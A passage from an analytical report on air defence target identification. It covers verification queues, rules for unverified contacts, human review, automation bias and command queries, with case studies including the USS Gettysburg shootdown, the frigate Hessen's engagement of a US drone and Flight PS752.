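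One of these assumptions is wasteful. The verifier keeps working on contacts that are already past the last firing range. Bocquet (2005), in *Queueing Theory with Reneging*, an Australian defence report, treats the identification of radar and sonar contacts as a queue that a contact can leave at any moment, even during the check. Bocquet's formula gives the share that run out of time if the verifier drops each contact at 200 seconds:

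| Arrivals per minute | Over 200 seconds, if the verifier finishes every check | Out of time, if the verifier drops expired contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 7% |
| 1.4 | 72% | 14% |
| 2 | Nearly all, eventually | 29% |

Dropping expired contacts stops one late check from delaying all the checks behind it. But the dropped contacts are still in the sky, and the system has to decide what to do about them.

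The order of the checks matters too. If a drone with 260 seconds left arrives just before a missile with 50, a verifier who takes them in order spends 40 seconds on the drone and cannot finish checking the missile. Taking the missile first leaves time for both. *Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging* (Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues, 2011) proved that serving the earliest deadline first loses the least work in a queue of this kind. The model lets the server switch tasks without losing any work, which a person with a half-finished camera check cannot do. It also treats all lost work alike, whereas missing a missile may be far worse than missing a reconnaissance drone. An enemy could exploit the rule by sending fast decoys, which would go to the front of the queue.

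Mistakes also lengthen the queue. *Servicing Impatient Tasks That Have Uncertain Outcomes* (Gaver and Jacobs, 1999) models tasks whose type the server may get wrong, so that some work has to be repeated and some ends too early. In the airfield's queue, if one check in five has to start again, the average check takes 50 seconds. At one arrival a minute, this raises the average time to a result from 120 seconds to 300, and 51% of contacts take longer than 200 seconds.

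Faster checks greatly shorten the wait when the verifier is nearly always busy. At 1.4 arrivals a minute, cutting the average check from 40 seconds to 30 reduces the average time to a result from 600 seconds to 100. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) studies software that recommends how thoroughly an operator should examine each task, and when to skip one. Skipping keeps the queue stable, but the system then immediately handles the skipped contact as it would any other unverified contact. In the paper's model, an operator's speed also varies with mental state, so a fixed average of 40 seconds may be wrong on both quiet and busy nights.

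Adding a second verifier who shares the queue works even better. At 1.4 arrivals a minute, the average time falls to about 51 seconds, and fewer than 2% of contacts take longer than 200 seconds.

### Swarms and distracted operators

On 19 July 2024 a Houthi drone from Yemen hit Tel Aviv and killed a man. Fabian (2024) reported in *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes* that the Israeli Air Force had tracked it for at least six minutes. That is longer than any of the invented windows above, but because of human error, nobody classified the drone as a threat. Air defences did not fire and no sirens sounded.

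The air force was dealing with another drone, from the east, at the same time. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv* (2024), both drones appeared on the same radar screen, and the operator either missed the blip from the one that hit Tel Aviv or dismissed it after months of false ones. Campa, Braverman and colleagues (2024) gave other reasons in *Iran Update, July 22, 2024*: the drone had used civilian flight corridors and had dropped off the radar. These explanations could all be true. According to Janes' *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, an air force official said that operators interpreted the radar data themselves rather than relying on automatic classification.

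The military responded by doubling the number of radar operators so that at least two people would be watching. Two operators who study the same contacts are less likely to overlook one, but they do not shorten the queue. If they divide the contacts between them, the queue shrinks, but each contact still gets only one look. A commander has to choose whether to use the extra operator to catch missed contacts or to shorten the queue.

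Something similar happened in September 2025, when a drone hit the terminal at Israel's Ramon Airport and lightly injured eight people. Israeli systems had detected the drone, but nobody had classified it as hostile, so it triggered neither interceptors nor alarms. Ynet News reported that the military intercepted three other drones near the Egyptian border at about the same time. The military found no sign of a technical fault. Neither attack involved a swarm, which suggests that a drone can get past a crew even when there are only a handful to track.

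Drones will be used in larger numbers. Ukraine's forces went from using about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Those drones flew along a whole front, so the figure doesn't show how often drones would reach any one crew. *Countering the Swarm* (2025) warns that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces in a war over Taiwan.

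A swarm also breaks the assumption of independent arrivals. If ten drones appear together and each check takes exactly 40 seconds, one verifier can check only six of them within the drone's 260-second window, even if no other contact appears all day. Four verifiers could check all ten in two minutes.

Software may help decide which six contacts to check. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a program that learns to rank the drones in a swarm by threat and gives the list to a human operator to approve or change. This puts the most dangerous drones first, but an operator who takes 40 seconds per approval still needs 400 seconds to approve ten.

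Field evidence is limited. U.S. Africa Command tested a defence against several drones attacking together in April and May 2026. It said the system detected and tracked them and cued defending drones in near real time, but DroneXL (2026) noted that the command released no confirmed number of interceptions. Tracking several drones at once does not establish which of them are hostile.

### When the time runs out

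Suppose the checks resolve 90% of the earlier 1,000 contacts correctly in time. The other 100 are still unverified when the window closes, so the hold needs a second default for them. If these 100 are typical, two are hostile. Firing on all of them produces 98 false engagements, and sparing them all produces two missed threats. The hold has cut the number of errors to a tenth, but firing by default still produces 49 false engagements for each missed threat it prevents.

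Attackers may be over-represented among the contacts still unidentified when time runs out, because a hostile drone that flies low and avoids cameras is harder to verify than an airliner. If ten of the 100 were hostile, there would be nine non-hostile contacts for every hostile one. Commanders can estimate the hostile share only if the system logs these contacts and someone later establishes what they were.

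Militaries have made mistakes both by firing on unidentified contacts and by holding fire. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen could not identify a drone over the Red Sea, concluded that it was a threat and fired two missiles. The American drone survived only because a technical error made both missiles miss, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down an F/A-18 Fighter Over the Red Sea* (2024). The Israeli Air Force did not intercept a suspicious drone near other aircraft, partly because it might have been civilian, and the drone hit a residential building in Yavne, according to i24NEWS's *IDF probe says Air Force at fault for Houthi UAV*. The investigation also blamed a "lack of continuous surveillance".

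A less extreme rule is to shrink the defended zone, so that an unverified contact becomes a target only if it is heading for a small area around the most important buildings. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships at short range, uses a similar test. It engages only targets that are approaching, whose predicted path hits the defended point and whose speed is within set limits, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Another less extreme rule is to try a non-lethal measure, such as jamming the contact's radio link or navigation.

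The table compares these rules for the 100 leftover contacts. It assumes that one of the two hostile contacts and ten of the others are heading for the small zone, and that jamming stops one hostile contact out of two.

| Rule when time runs out | False engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on all | 98 | 0 |
| Spare all | 0 | 2 |
| Fire only on those heading for the small zone | 10 | 1 |
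| Jam all, fire on none | 0 | 1 |

On these figures, the small zone does the least harm if a missed threat is between 10 and 88 times as bad as a false engagement. Below that range, sparing everything does less harm, and above it, firing on everything does. But the small zone leaves people outside it unprotected, and an attacker who knows its limits can aim elsewhere or turn in late. It also suits a ship better than an airfield, where friendly aircraft head straight for the defended point to land. The Tornado was descending towards its base when the Patriot crew saw it coming at them.

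The table makes jamming look best only because it omits jamming's effects on the other 98 contacts. Jamming could crash a friendly drone or disrupt an airliner's navigation, and it may have no effect on a drone that follows a preset route without a radio link. The Mitchell Institute (2026) recommends combining non-kinetic defences with weapons, dispersal and deception in one layered system.

The choice of rule matters more as traffic rises. In the queue where the verifier drops expired contacts, about 72 per 1,000 contacts expire at one arrival a minute, and about 144 per 1,000 at 1.4 arrivals a minute. An enemy can increase the number that expire by sending cheap decoys, which help real attackers get through if the system spares unverified contacts.

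A system can warn people about a contact without firing on it. In Tel Aviv, Ramon and Yavne, the alarm and the decision to fire both depended on the hostile label, so people on the ground got no warning either. If a system sounded the alarm only for the 11 unverified contacts heading for the small zone, one alarm in 11 would be for a real attack.

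## What a human reviewer changes

A human reviewer checks a system's label, or its recommendation to fire, before launch. The reviewer can correct a bad default label only if they can act in time and either have evidence the software lacked or interpret the same evidence better. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg considered two unidentified contacts over the Red Sea and fired on both, mistaking American fighters coming in to land for cruise missiles.

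### The steps of a review

Suppose the software at the airfield has labelled a silent aircraft hostile and recommends firing a missile. A review then has five steps:

1. The software shows the reviewer the track, its label and the recommendation.
2. The reviewer compares the label with any other evidence, such as a camera image or a call to the control tower.
3. The reviewer keeps the label or changes it.
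4. The reviewer approves the shot, rejects it or does nothing.
5. The system sends any change of label to the other units that hold the track, and records who made it.

The information on the screen limits which errors a reviewer can find. A screen that shows only "hostile" gives the reviewer nothing to check. If it also shows that the label is based on a missing IFF reply, and that the interrogator failed ten minutes ago, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the label.

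Changing the label in step 3 is different from rejecting the shot in step 4. If the reviewer rejects the shot but leaves the label at hostile, a neighbouring battery still sees a hostile track and may fire on it. The effect of a new label depends on the standing order. Relabelling the aircraft from hostile to unknown removes permission to fire under weapons tight, but not under weapons free. A reviewer with only "approve" and "reject" buttons can't change the label.

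Software that recalculates labels every few seconds may overwrite the reviewer's correction, so the system needs a rule for which label takes precedence and for how long. The reviewer's label shouldn't be permanent, since the aircraft may later do something the reviewer had not seen.

In step 4, the system may either wait for a reviewer's approval before it fires or fire unless a reviewer rejects the target. To compare the two rules with invented figures, suppose the software recommends firing on 100 contacts, of which 60 are hostile and 40 are not. Among the contacts a reviewer gets to in time, the reviewer rejects 75% of the non-hostile ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the hostile ones.

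| Arrangement | False engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, and the system fires on all 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Fires unless the reviewer says no; half reviewed in time | 25 | 3 |
| Fires only if the reviewer says yes; half reviewed in time | 5 | 33 |
| Either rule; all reviewed in time | 10 | 6 |

The two rules give different results only for contacts that nobody reviews, so choosing between them means choosing another default. As queues lengthen, that default applies to more contacts.

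### What a second look adds

The silent contact on an attack-like course in the earlier example had a 71% chance of being hostile. A reviewer who sees only the same silence and the same course has no new information about the aircraft, so the probability is still 71%, even though the reviewer may feel more certain.

The probability that this contact is hostile rises to 99.5% if the camera from the earlier example confirms it, and falls to about 20% if it doesn't. Either result could change the decision at a firing threshold of 50% or 90%, so a mediocre reviewer with a camera can be more useful than an excellent reviewer without one.

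A second look at the same display catches mistakes in reading it, such as the false report aboard USS Vincennes that an aircraft was descending. Suppose the display is wrong about eight contacts in 100 and the first operator misreads four others. A careful second reader may catch most of the four misreadings, but will accept the eight display errors as readily as the first did.

Evidence is independent if the fault that produced the doubtful label could not also have produced the evidence. A list of aircraft still in the air, a voice on the landing frequency or another ship's track can meet this test without a new sensor.

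### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An air defence crew can show either tendency, and automation bias makes their review look more thorough than it is.

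An older experiment dealt directly with the label "unknown". In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid for individual soldiers that works like IFF. It reports a friend if a person's transponder replies, and "unknown" if there is no reply. In a simulation, 24 participants had to identify targets with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was.

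The measure of reliance was the change in each participant's response bias, which is how readily someone treats a target as hostile. Response bias is separate from the ability to tell targets apart. For example, one shooter might fire on 90% of enemies and 40% of friends, and another on 60% of enemies and 10% of friends. By the standard formula in signal detection theory, the two shooters distinguish friends from enemies equally well, but the first needs much less evidence to fire.

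Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who did not. Participants' beliefs about its reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on the aid, although their trust in it correlated with both. So a reviewer may hold an accurate view of a system and still not act on that view. This was a small simulation with a simple aid, and it does not show how an experienced crew would behave with a current one. Its suggestion to display, with each "unknown" on a screen, how often such contacts have turned out to be hostile still seems right.

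Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a national security scenario and could revise their first answer after receiving advice from either a human or an AI system. Descriptions of how much testing the adviser had undergone also varied, so the researchers could see who switched answers and after what kind of advice.

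People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The study can't establish that a short training course makes reviewers worse, because the researchers did not assign people their level of knowledge, and people who know more about AI differ in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public who were not under attack.

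In both experiments, people could see the advice and weigh it. The crew of Gettysburg, however, did not know that the equipment they relied on had stopped giving them the right information.

### USS Gettysburg: the weeks before

The carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts entered the Red Sea in mid-December 2024 to defend shipping against Houthi missiles and drones. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air and missile defence. The Navy released its heavily redacted investigation of the shootdown a year later, as part of a package summarised in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

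The ship had little practice with the aircraft it was protecting. It operated with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Air Force Times reported that one strike group official told investigators they never got the chance to say "that does not work" and try something else.

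The equipment was unreliable too. The officer of the watch's logbook recorded an average of eleven faults a day in Mode 5, the current military IFF, during the preceding week. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, adds that the IFF failed and the crew reset it five times in the last five hours without telling the strike group. Under the group's standing orders, every American ship was expected to have fully working IFF, so the group's staff had no reason to treat Gettysburg's labels with extra caution.

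These faults were sometimes hard to recognize. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members told investigators that old IFF returns stayed on the screen, some Mode 5 replies did not appear, and some replies did not match the tracks on the ships' shared network. An operator who sees a blank screen knows that something has failed, but if only a few replies are missing from a full screen, the operator may reasonably think that those aircraft didn't answer.

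### The night of the shootdown

On 21 December, Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The crew of Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strike. According to Shukla, they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which omitted the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets.

The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. By late evening most aircraft had landed, but two fighter patrols, a radar plane and the jets serving as refuelling tankers were still flying. Air Force Times found that observers on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier.

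Several things then limited what the crew knew. A new watch had just taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, and did not know about the IFF fault. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar plane was also having trouble with its radar. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets on their way to the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the team decided they were cruise missiles.

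According to Shukla's chronology, the ship detected the two tracks at 23:23 Greenwich time. The officer in charge of air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain were involved in the decision. At 23:24 the ship radioed that it was engaging the first track, and fired in what the captain took to be self-defence. Air Force Times puts the shots at 23:25 to 23:26. On either account, the crew had only a minute or two to decide.

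The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. Its crew saw the missile launch and thought it was meant for a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected just before it destroyed the aircraft. A helicopter later recovered both crew members.

About 40 seconds after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at the second jet, which was five nautical miles behind the first. The jet's crew had seen the explosion and made a Mayday call. They turned on the afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship's helicopter was close by during the second launch. The helicopter's crew had received no warning of the first launch, and the flash had dazzled them through their night-vision goggles.

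The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. The published accounts do not explain why.

### Five minutes without an order

Nobody on the ship could fire that night without the captain's approval. The strike group used a second kind of review, which the Navy calls command by negation, under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior objects. Gettysburg's radio announcement gave the group's staff the chance to object, and the engagement continued because they didn't.

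At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread among the staff that this might be friendly fire. But investigators found that the battle watch captain, who ran the staff's watch, did not order the ship to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. That is about seven times the gap between the two launches. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

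Someone had about 40 seconds to recognise the error and order the cruiser's crew not to fire at the second jet. Investigators nevertheless concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. A "hold fire" order could still have helped after launch, because it also covers missiles in flight. The second jet's crew survived because of how they flew.

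Command by negation suits real missile attacks because a missile may arrive before a request for permission is answered. Shukla argues that it depends on everyone having a clear and shared picture, and that the group should have imposed tighter control once it knew its IFF and data links had faults. This is persuasive, but such a rule needs accurate fault reports. The staff had no reason to tighten control over a ship whose IFF they believed was working. After repeated IFF failures, a system could automatically warn the staff and require a second person's approval before firing on any contact whose label depends on a missing reply. This requirement would need an exception for missiles seconds from impact, defined narrowly enough to exclude a jet on its landing approach.

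### Why the review failed

Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him, and found that action at several other levels could have prevented it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reported that crew members had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, although the jets were labelled "unknown" and it was people who judged them hostile.

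Two false beliefs could have been enough to take the crew from "unknown" to "missile". Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten contacts approaching the carrier were friendly aircraft and one in ten was a missile. With the IFF broken, silence doesn't change those odds, so a silent contact has a 10% chance of being a missile. A crew who think the IFF works, and that only 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, would put the chance at 69%. If they also think the aircraft have landed, and so assume one friendly aircraft for every nine missiles, they would put it above 99%. They could reach that number without misreading the screen, and a second officer with the same two beliefs would agree with it.

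Better evidence was available, including the first jet's speed, its contact with the approach controllers and the number of aircraft still airborne. A phone call to the carrier could have corrected the most damaging belief, that everyone had landed.

An unofficial account suggests that someone on Gettysburg did identify the jets. ComNavOps (2025), an anonymous naval blogger, summarised an interview that Kevin Eyer, a retired cruiser captain, gave before the Navy released its report. In this version, the ship first identified the aircraft as friendly by IFF, but lost that label when it shut down its sensors for the helicopter. An electronic warfare operator then recognised the aircraft's emissions and entered "friendly", but a known software fault stopped the system from registering the change. He also said aloud that the aircraft were friendly, but in the noise nobody who could have stopped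 the shot took it in.

Eyer had no official access, and the public accounts of the investigation do not confirm the story. They describe reduced radar coverage, not a complete shutdown. If the part about the operator is true, a person had the right answer at step 3, but the system did not pass it on at step 5. A system should therefore confirm to the reviewer that a new label has taken effect, and warn them prominently if it has not.

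### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement is about equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, but the same article lists the malfunctioning IFF among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. TWZ quotes the investigators' conclusion, which names the ship's deficient IFF and data links alongside its poorly prepared crew. The faults clearly contributed, but in the investigators' view they did not excuse the decision, because the captain had been able to understand and mitigate them.

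Task & Purpose described the jets as returning from airstrikes, while The Aviationist and Shukla said the one Gettysburg shot down was returning from refuelling other aircraft. Press reports also differ on the captain's departure in January 2025. Air Force Times said the Navy relieved him of his post, while The Washington Times said this followed a standard two-year tour. In naval usage, "relieved" can describe a dismissal or an ordinary handover, so the word alone doesn't show whether he was punished.

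The Navy has not helped settle the question. A senior official told reporters that accountability measures ranged from removing someone's watch qualification until they requalified to procedures under military law. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," the official said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

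### Repairs and retraining

After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg shares with many other warships. An official told reporters that the problem in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue", and said the software repairs were still under way in December 2025. TWZ reported that the Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units. According to Shukla, the group flew much less in the short term and tightened its air defence procedures.

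Software repairs should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear as unknown, but they won't correct a crew's mistaken belief that all their aircraft have landed. That mistake calls for better planning and a shared count of the aircraft still flying, and training may also help. The public version of the report redacts many of the conclusions and doesn't show whether the Navy changed the rule that let the staff's silence count as consent.

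Responsibility extended above the ship's crew. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. He believed an accurate assessment would have prompted more questions and better support for the crew.

### Whether review under time pressure is only nominal

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that the human role in some air defence decisions has become meaningless. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems with automated features and studied four that were involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They write that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. They also argue that the machines work too fast for operators, and that the remaining human task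 is small but "impossibly complex".

For a person's control to be real, in their view, the operator must:

- understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses
- understand the situation outside
- be able to question the system's output instead of over-trusting it

They add that the operator should also be able to abort an attack. The captain of Gettysburg could do that and had full authority over the missiles, but none of the other three conditions was met that night. The watch did not know that the IFF was failing, the captain had lost track of the situation, and the team did not question the picture in front of them.

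The Navy's investigators explain such failures differently. They found that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not back one another up. If so, the minute or two available was long enough for a real review. The two views can be reconciled, because the group as a whole had enough information, but it was scattered among the approach controllers, the staff's displays and a logbook of IFF faults, and the captain had to decide with what reached him. Bode and Watts warn that training is necessary but not a complete solution. Gettysburg supports them, since better-trained officers would still have needed someone to tell them about the faults.

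This evidence can't show how often review fails, though, because it comes from systems selected for their involvement in disasters. When a crew correctly declines to fire, there is usually no public report. By December 2024, Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy forces in the region more than 200 times in a little over a year, according to a chart in the investigation. Crews must have reviewed many friendly and civilian contacts in that period and left them alone. Nobody has published a count of those decisions, so the rate of wrongful shots per review is unknown.

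Reviewers have shown restraint in individual cases. The captain of Vincennes at first held his fire because his ship had detected no fighter radar signals, so his review drew on separate evidence. The crew of the frigate Sides reportedly judged the same airliner non-hostile. Gettysburg's third target survived, but the reason is unknown, so that case is weak evidence. Together, these cases show that people under pressure do not always approve what the system or the crew puts to them.

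Restraint does not prove that review is good, as the attacks on USS Stark and Tel Aviv showed. A reviewer who rejects every engagement prevents false ones, but also stops the system from firing at real threats.

A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of whether they are really checking the recommendations. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, a good reviewer might reject nine of the wrong ones and one correct one. A reviewer who rejects ten at random would, on average, reject one wrong recommendation and nine correct ones. Both approve 90%. To tell them apart, an examiner has to plant known errors in a simulator and count how many the reviewer catches.

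For a crew like Gettysburg's, the planted errors should include an IFF set that fails without an obvious warning, a friendly jet that is not on the list, and a superior who must say no within 40 seconds. If crews catch these errors no more often than chance, their approval adds delay without adding protection. If crews catch them only when a camera or a voice from the carrier gives them new information, the designer should pay for the camera and the voice link before adding another person to watch the same screen.

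## Asking command and allies before firing

A command query is a question about a contact's identity that passes between a firing unit and a higher headquarters or allied forces before anyone fires. Someone at the other end of a voice link may know whose aircraft it is, or may know of flight plans and separate missions that no local sensor would reveal. The difficulty is that a reply may not come. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile operator near Tehran fired without a reply from his command and brought down an airliner, killing all 176 people aboard.

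### How a query works

Suppose the aircraft near the airfield is still unknown after the radar and IFF checks. A query then has five steps:

1. The crew or the software sends the track's position, height, course and speed, with the time, by data link, text chat or voice radio.
2. The receiving station acknowledges the message.
3. People there compare the track with their own radar picture, the day's flight plans and any missions missing from the shared display. If necessary, they ask others, such as civil air traffic control or another country's forces.
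4. They answer before a stated deadline.
5. The crew updates the label and records who answered and on what evidence.

A headquarters can also start the exchange by asking the battery about a track on the shared display.

A message to headquarters about an unidentified aircraft often contains two questions, "What is it?" and "May we fire?" If headquarters answers only the second, the aircraft is still unidentified, and the software should keep labeling it "unknown" whatever the order.

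For the question about identity, the possible results are:

| Result of the query | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| "Yes, it's ours", with a matching position and course | Friend |
| "It's a civilian flight", with a matching position and course | Neutral |
| "It's an enemy", with evidence | Hostile, if the evidence meets the criteria in force |
| "No, it isn't ours" | Still unknown, but more likely to be hostile |
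| Acknowledgement, but no answer by the deadline | Still unknown, and perhaps somewhat more likely to be hostile |
| No acknowledgement | Still unknown, with the query logged as "not delivered" |

A "yes" counts only if it comes with a matching position, because a headquarters with a drone in the area might otherwise mistake a nearby attacker for its own. A failed link (last row), like a broken IFF interrogator, provides no evidence about the aircraft.

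### What silence is worth

Suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, where "friendly" means anything that is not hostile, including airliners. Suppose also that the message reaches command and allies, and that they never claim a hostile aircraft by mistake. How strongly their silence suggests that the aircraft is hostile then depends on what share of friendly aircraft they would have claimed.

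If an aircraft is initially as likely to be friendly as hostile, and command and allies would claim 95% of friendly aircraft, then 5% of friendly aircraft and all hostile ones go unclaimed. The odds that an unclaimed aircraft is hostile are therefore 100 to 5, a probability of 95%. If command and allies would claim only 60% of friendly aircraft, the odds are 100 to 40 and the probability is 71%.

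| Share of friendly aircraft that those asked would claim | Probability hostile after silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 10% | 53% |
| None, because the message did not arrive | 50% |

With a firing threshold of 90%, the crew could fire only in the first case. Even then, they need to know that the message arrived. If there is a 30% chance that it did not, the 95% probability falls to 75%. An automatic receipt would remove that doubt, and software can send one faster than a person can say "received".

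Asking more people helps only if they know about different aircraft. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be friendly or not, and one headquarters would claim 10% of friendly aircraft while an allied one would claim another 50%. If the first doesn't claim the contact, the probability that it isn't friendly rises only to 53%. If neither claims it, the probability rises to 71%. Asking the first headquarters again adds nothing, and the other 40% of friendly aircraft belong to people nobody has asked.

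The share of friendly aircraft that a headquarters would claim also has to apply to aircraft like the one on the screen, which has already failed to answer IFF. A friendly aircraft that keeps its transponder off on purpose may be on a mission that few people know about, so a headquarters that would claim 95% of all friendly aircraft might claim only 60% of the silent ones. The people asked also cannot account for airliners if they have no civil flight data.

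To measure what share of queries get a correct answer before the deadline, commanders can send unannounced queries about aircraft whose identity they already know.

### The frigate Hessen and the American drone

The German frigate Hessen reached the Red Sea in late February 2024 to protect merchant ships from Houthi attacks. It belonged to Aspides, a new European Union operation. The United States led a separate operation, Prosperity Guardian, with its own chain of command.

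Soon after arriving, the ship detected a drone that did not identify itself. The crew tried the call procedure for identification without success, informed allied ships and aircraft in the area, and began defensive measures under the rules of engagement, according to a briefing to the German parliament quoted in *"Hesse" on fire*, from the German naval magazine marineforum. The magazine also reports that queries to both coalitions produced no result. The ship then fired two long-range missiles, which both missed.

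The target was an American MQ-9 Reaper, as a US defence official confirmed to Sprenger, an editor at Defense News. Sprenger also reported that its transponder was off. The sources give different dates: 24 February in the parliamentary briefing, the night of the 25th in marineforum's own account, Monday the 26th in B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted*, and the 27th according to the American official.

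The accounts also differ on what the allies' silence meant. The German defence ministry said the frigate attacked only after none of its allies had reported a drone in the area, according to AFP's *German navy almost shot down US drone in Red Sea* (2024). That suggests the allies received the question and found no match. But the ministry's spokesman, Michael Stempfle, said communications with other allied operators "didn't work", according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. If the question never reached the allies, their silence was not evidence that the drone wasn't theirs.

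Even a clear "not ours" would have been weak evidence. Der Spiegel reported that the drone might have been on an American counter-terrorism mission unrelated to the shipping operation. According to AFP, the Frankfurter Allgemeine newspaper called it "common knowledge" that such American drones flew in the region. The magazine marineforum offers an unofficial explanation, suggesting that the relevant American office either lacked a full picture or was not meant to have one. It adds that US ships in some operations do not share their data-link picture with allies outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries. If planners knew about the separate flights, they had little reason to expect the coalitions to claim 95% of friendly drones.

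The head of the German Navy, Jan Christian Kaack, defended the ship's commander. He said the decision followed the agreed rules and came "after consultation with command", and that he would have done the same. The consultation was a weak safeguard against this error, because superiors who did not know about the American flight could not identify it either. A crew should first ask whoever might own the aircraft, and that may not be the next headquarters up.

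Kaack's defence is stronger on the consequences of error. The Reaper had nobody aboard, and B2 reports that 15 merchant ships were in the area. If a missed threat is four times as bad as a false engagement, the firing threshold is a 20% chance that the contact is hostile. A contact at 50% would stay above that threshold even if its silence were no evidence either way. But marineforum notes that the drone was flying at less than 500 km/h and passing the ship, not heading straight for it, so there may have been time for another query. The arrangements for answering queries look more at fault than the decision to fire.

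Stempfle said corrective measures were already in place but did not publicly describe them in these accounts. One useful measure would be an office that can answer "do not fire" without revealing who owns the drone or what it is doing. The crew would then know not to fire, even though the contact would still be labeled unknown.

### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting a counterattack, it placed mobile missile units around Tehran and put them on high alert, but kept the city's international airport open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off at 06:12 on a normal course, with military clearance.

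Iran's accident investigators said in their final report, published in March 2021, that human error had left the missile unit's direction system 105 degrees out of line. The Government of Canada's experts agreed in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) that this would probably have made an aircraft leaving the airport, south-east of the unit, appear to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

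| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies the airliner as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | By Iran's account, he reports it to the Coordination Center, but the message does not arrive |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

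An Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide and mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile. In the timeline, 43 seconds passed between the classification and the first launch, 20 of them after the attempted message. Hajizadeh also said the air defence network had warned units several times that night about incoming cruise missiles, so the operator had reason to expect one.

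Iran had a rule for unanswered queries. Janes (2020) reported that a standing order required the unit to hold fire unless the centre authorised it to engage. Iran's 2020 report, as quoted by OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operators, also treated firing without contact as a breach of procedure. But the operator took the lack of an answer to mean that the decision was his.

Janes noted that the centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have recognised the alignment error if the message had arrived. That is plausible, but an answer could also have made things worse. An officer who checked only the reported position, which was wrong, might have found no aircraft there and replied "no match". A more careful officer would have asked why the battery could see a target where the centre's radar showed nothing, and whether the battery could see the departing airliner.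 A query should therefore compare nearby tracks as well as the one in doubt.

Canada accepted that the operator probably misidentified the airliner, and knew of nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without approval. It disputed much of the rest:

- Canada's team could not confirm that the operator had ever tried to send the message.
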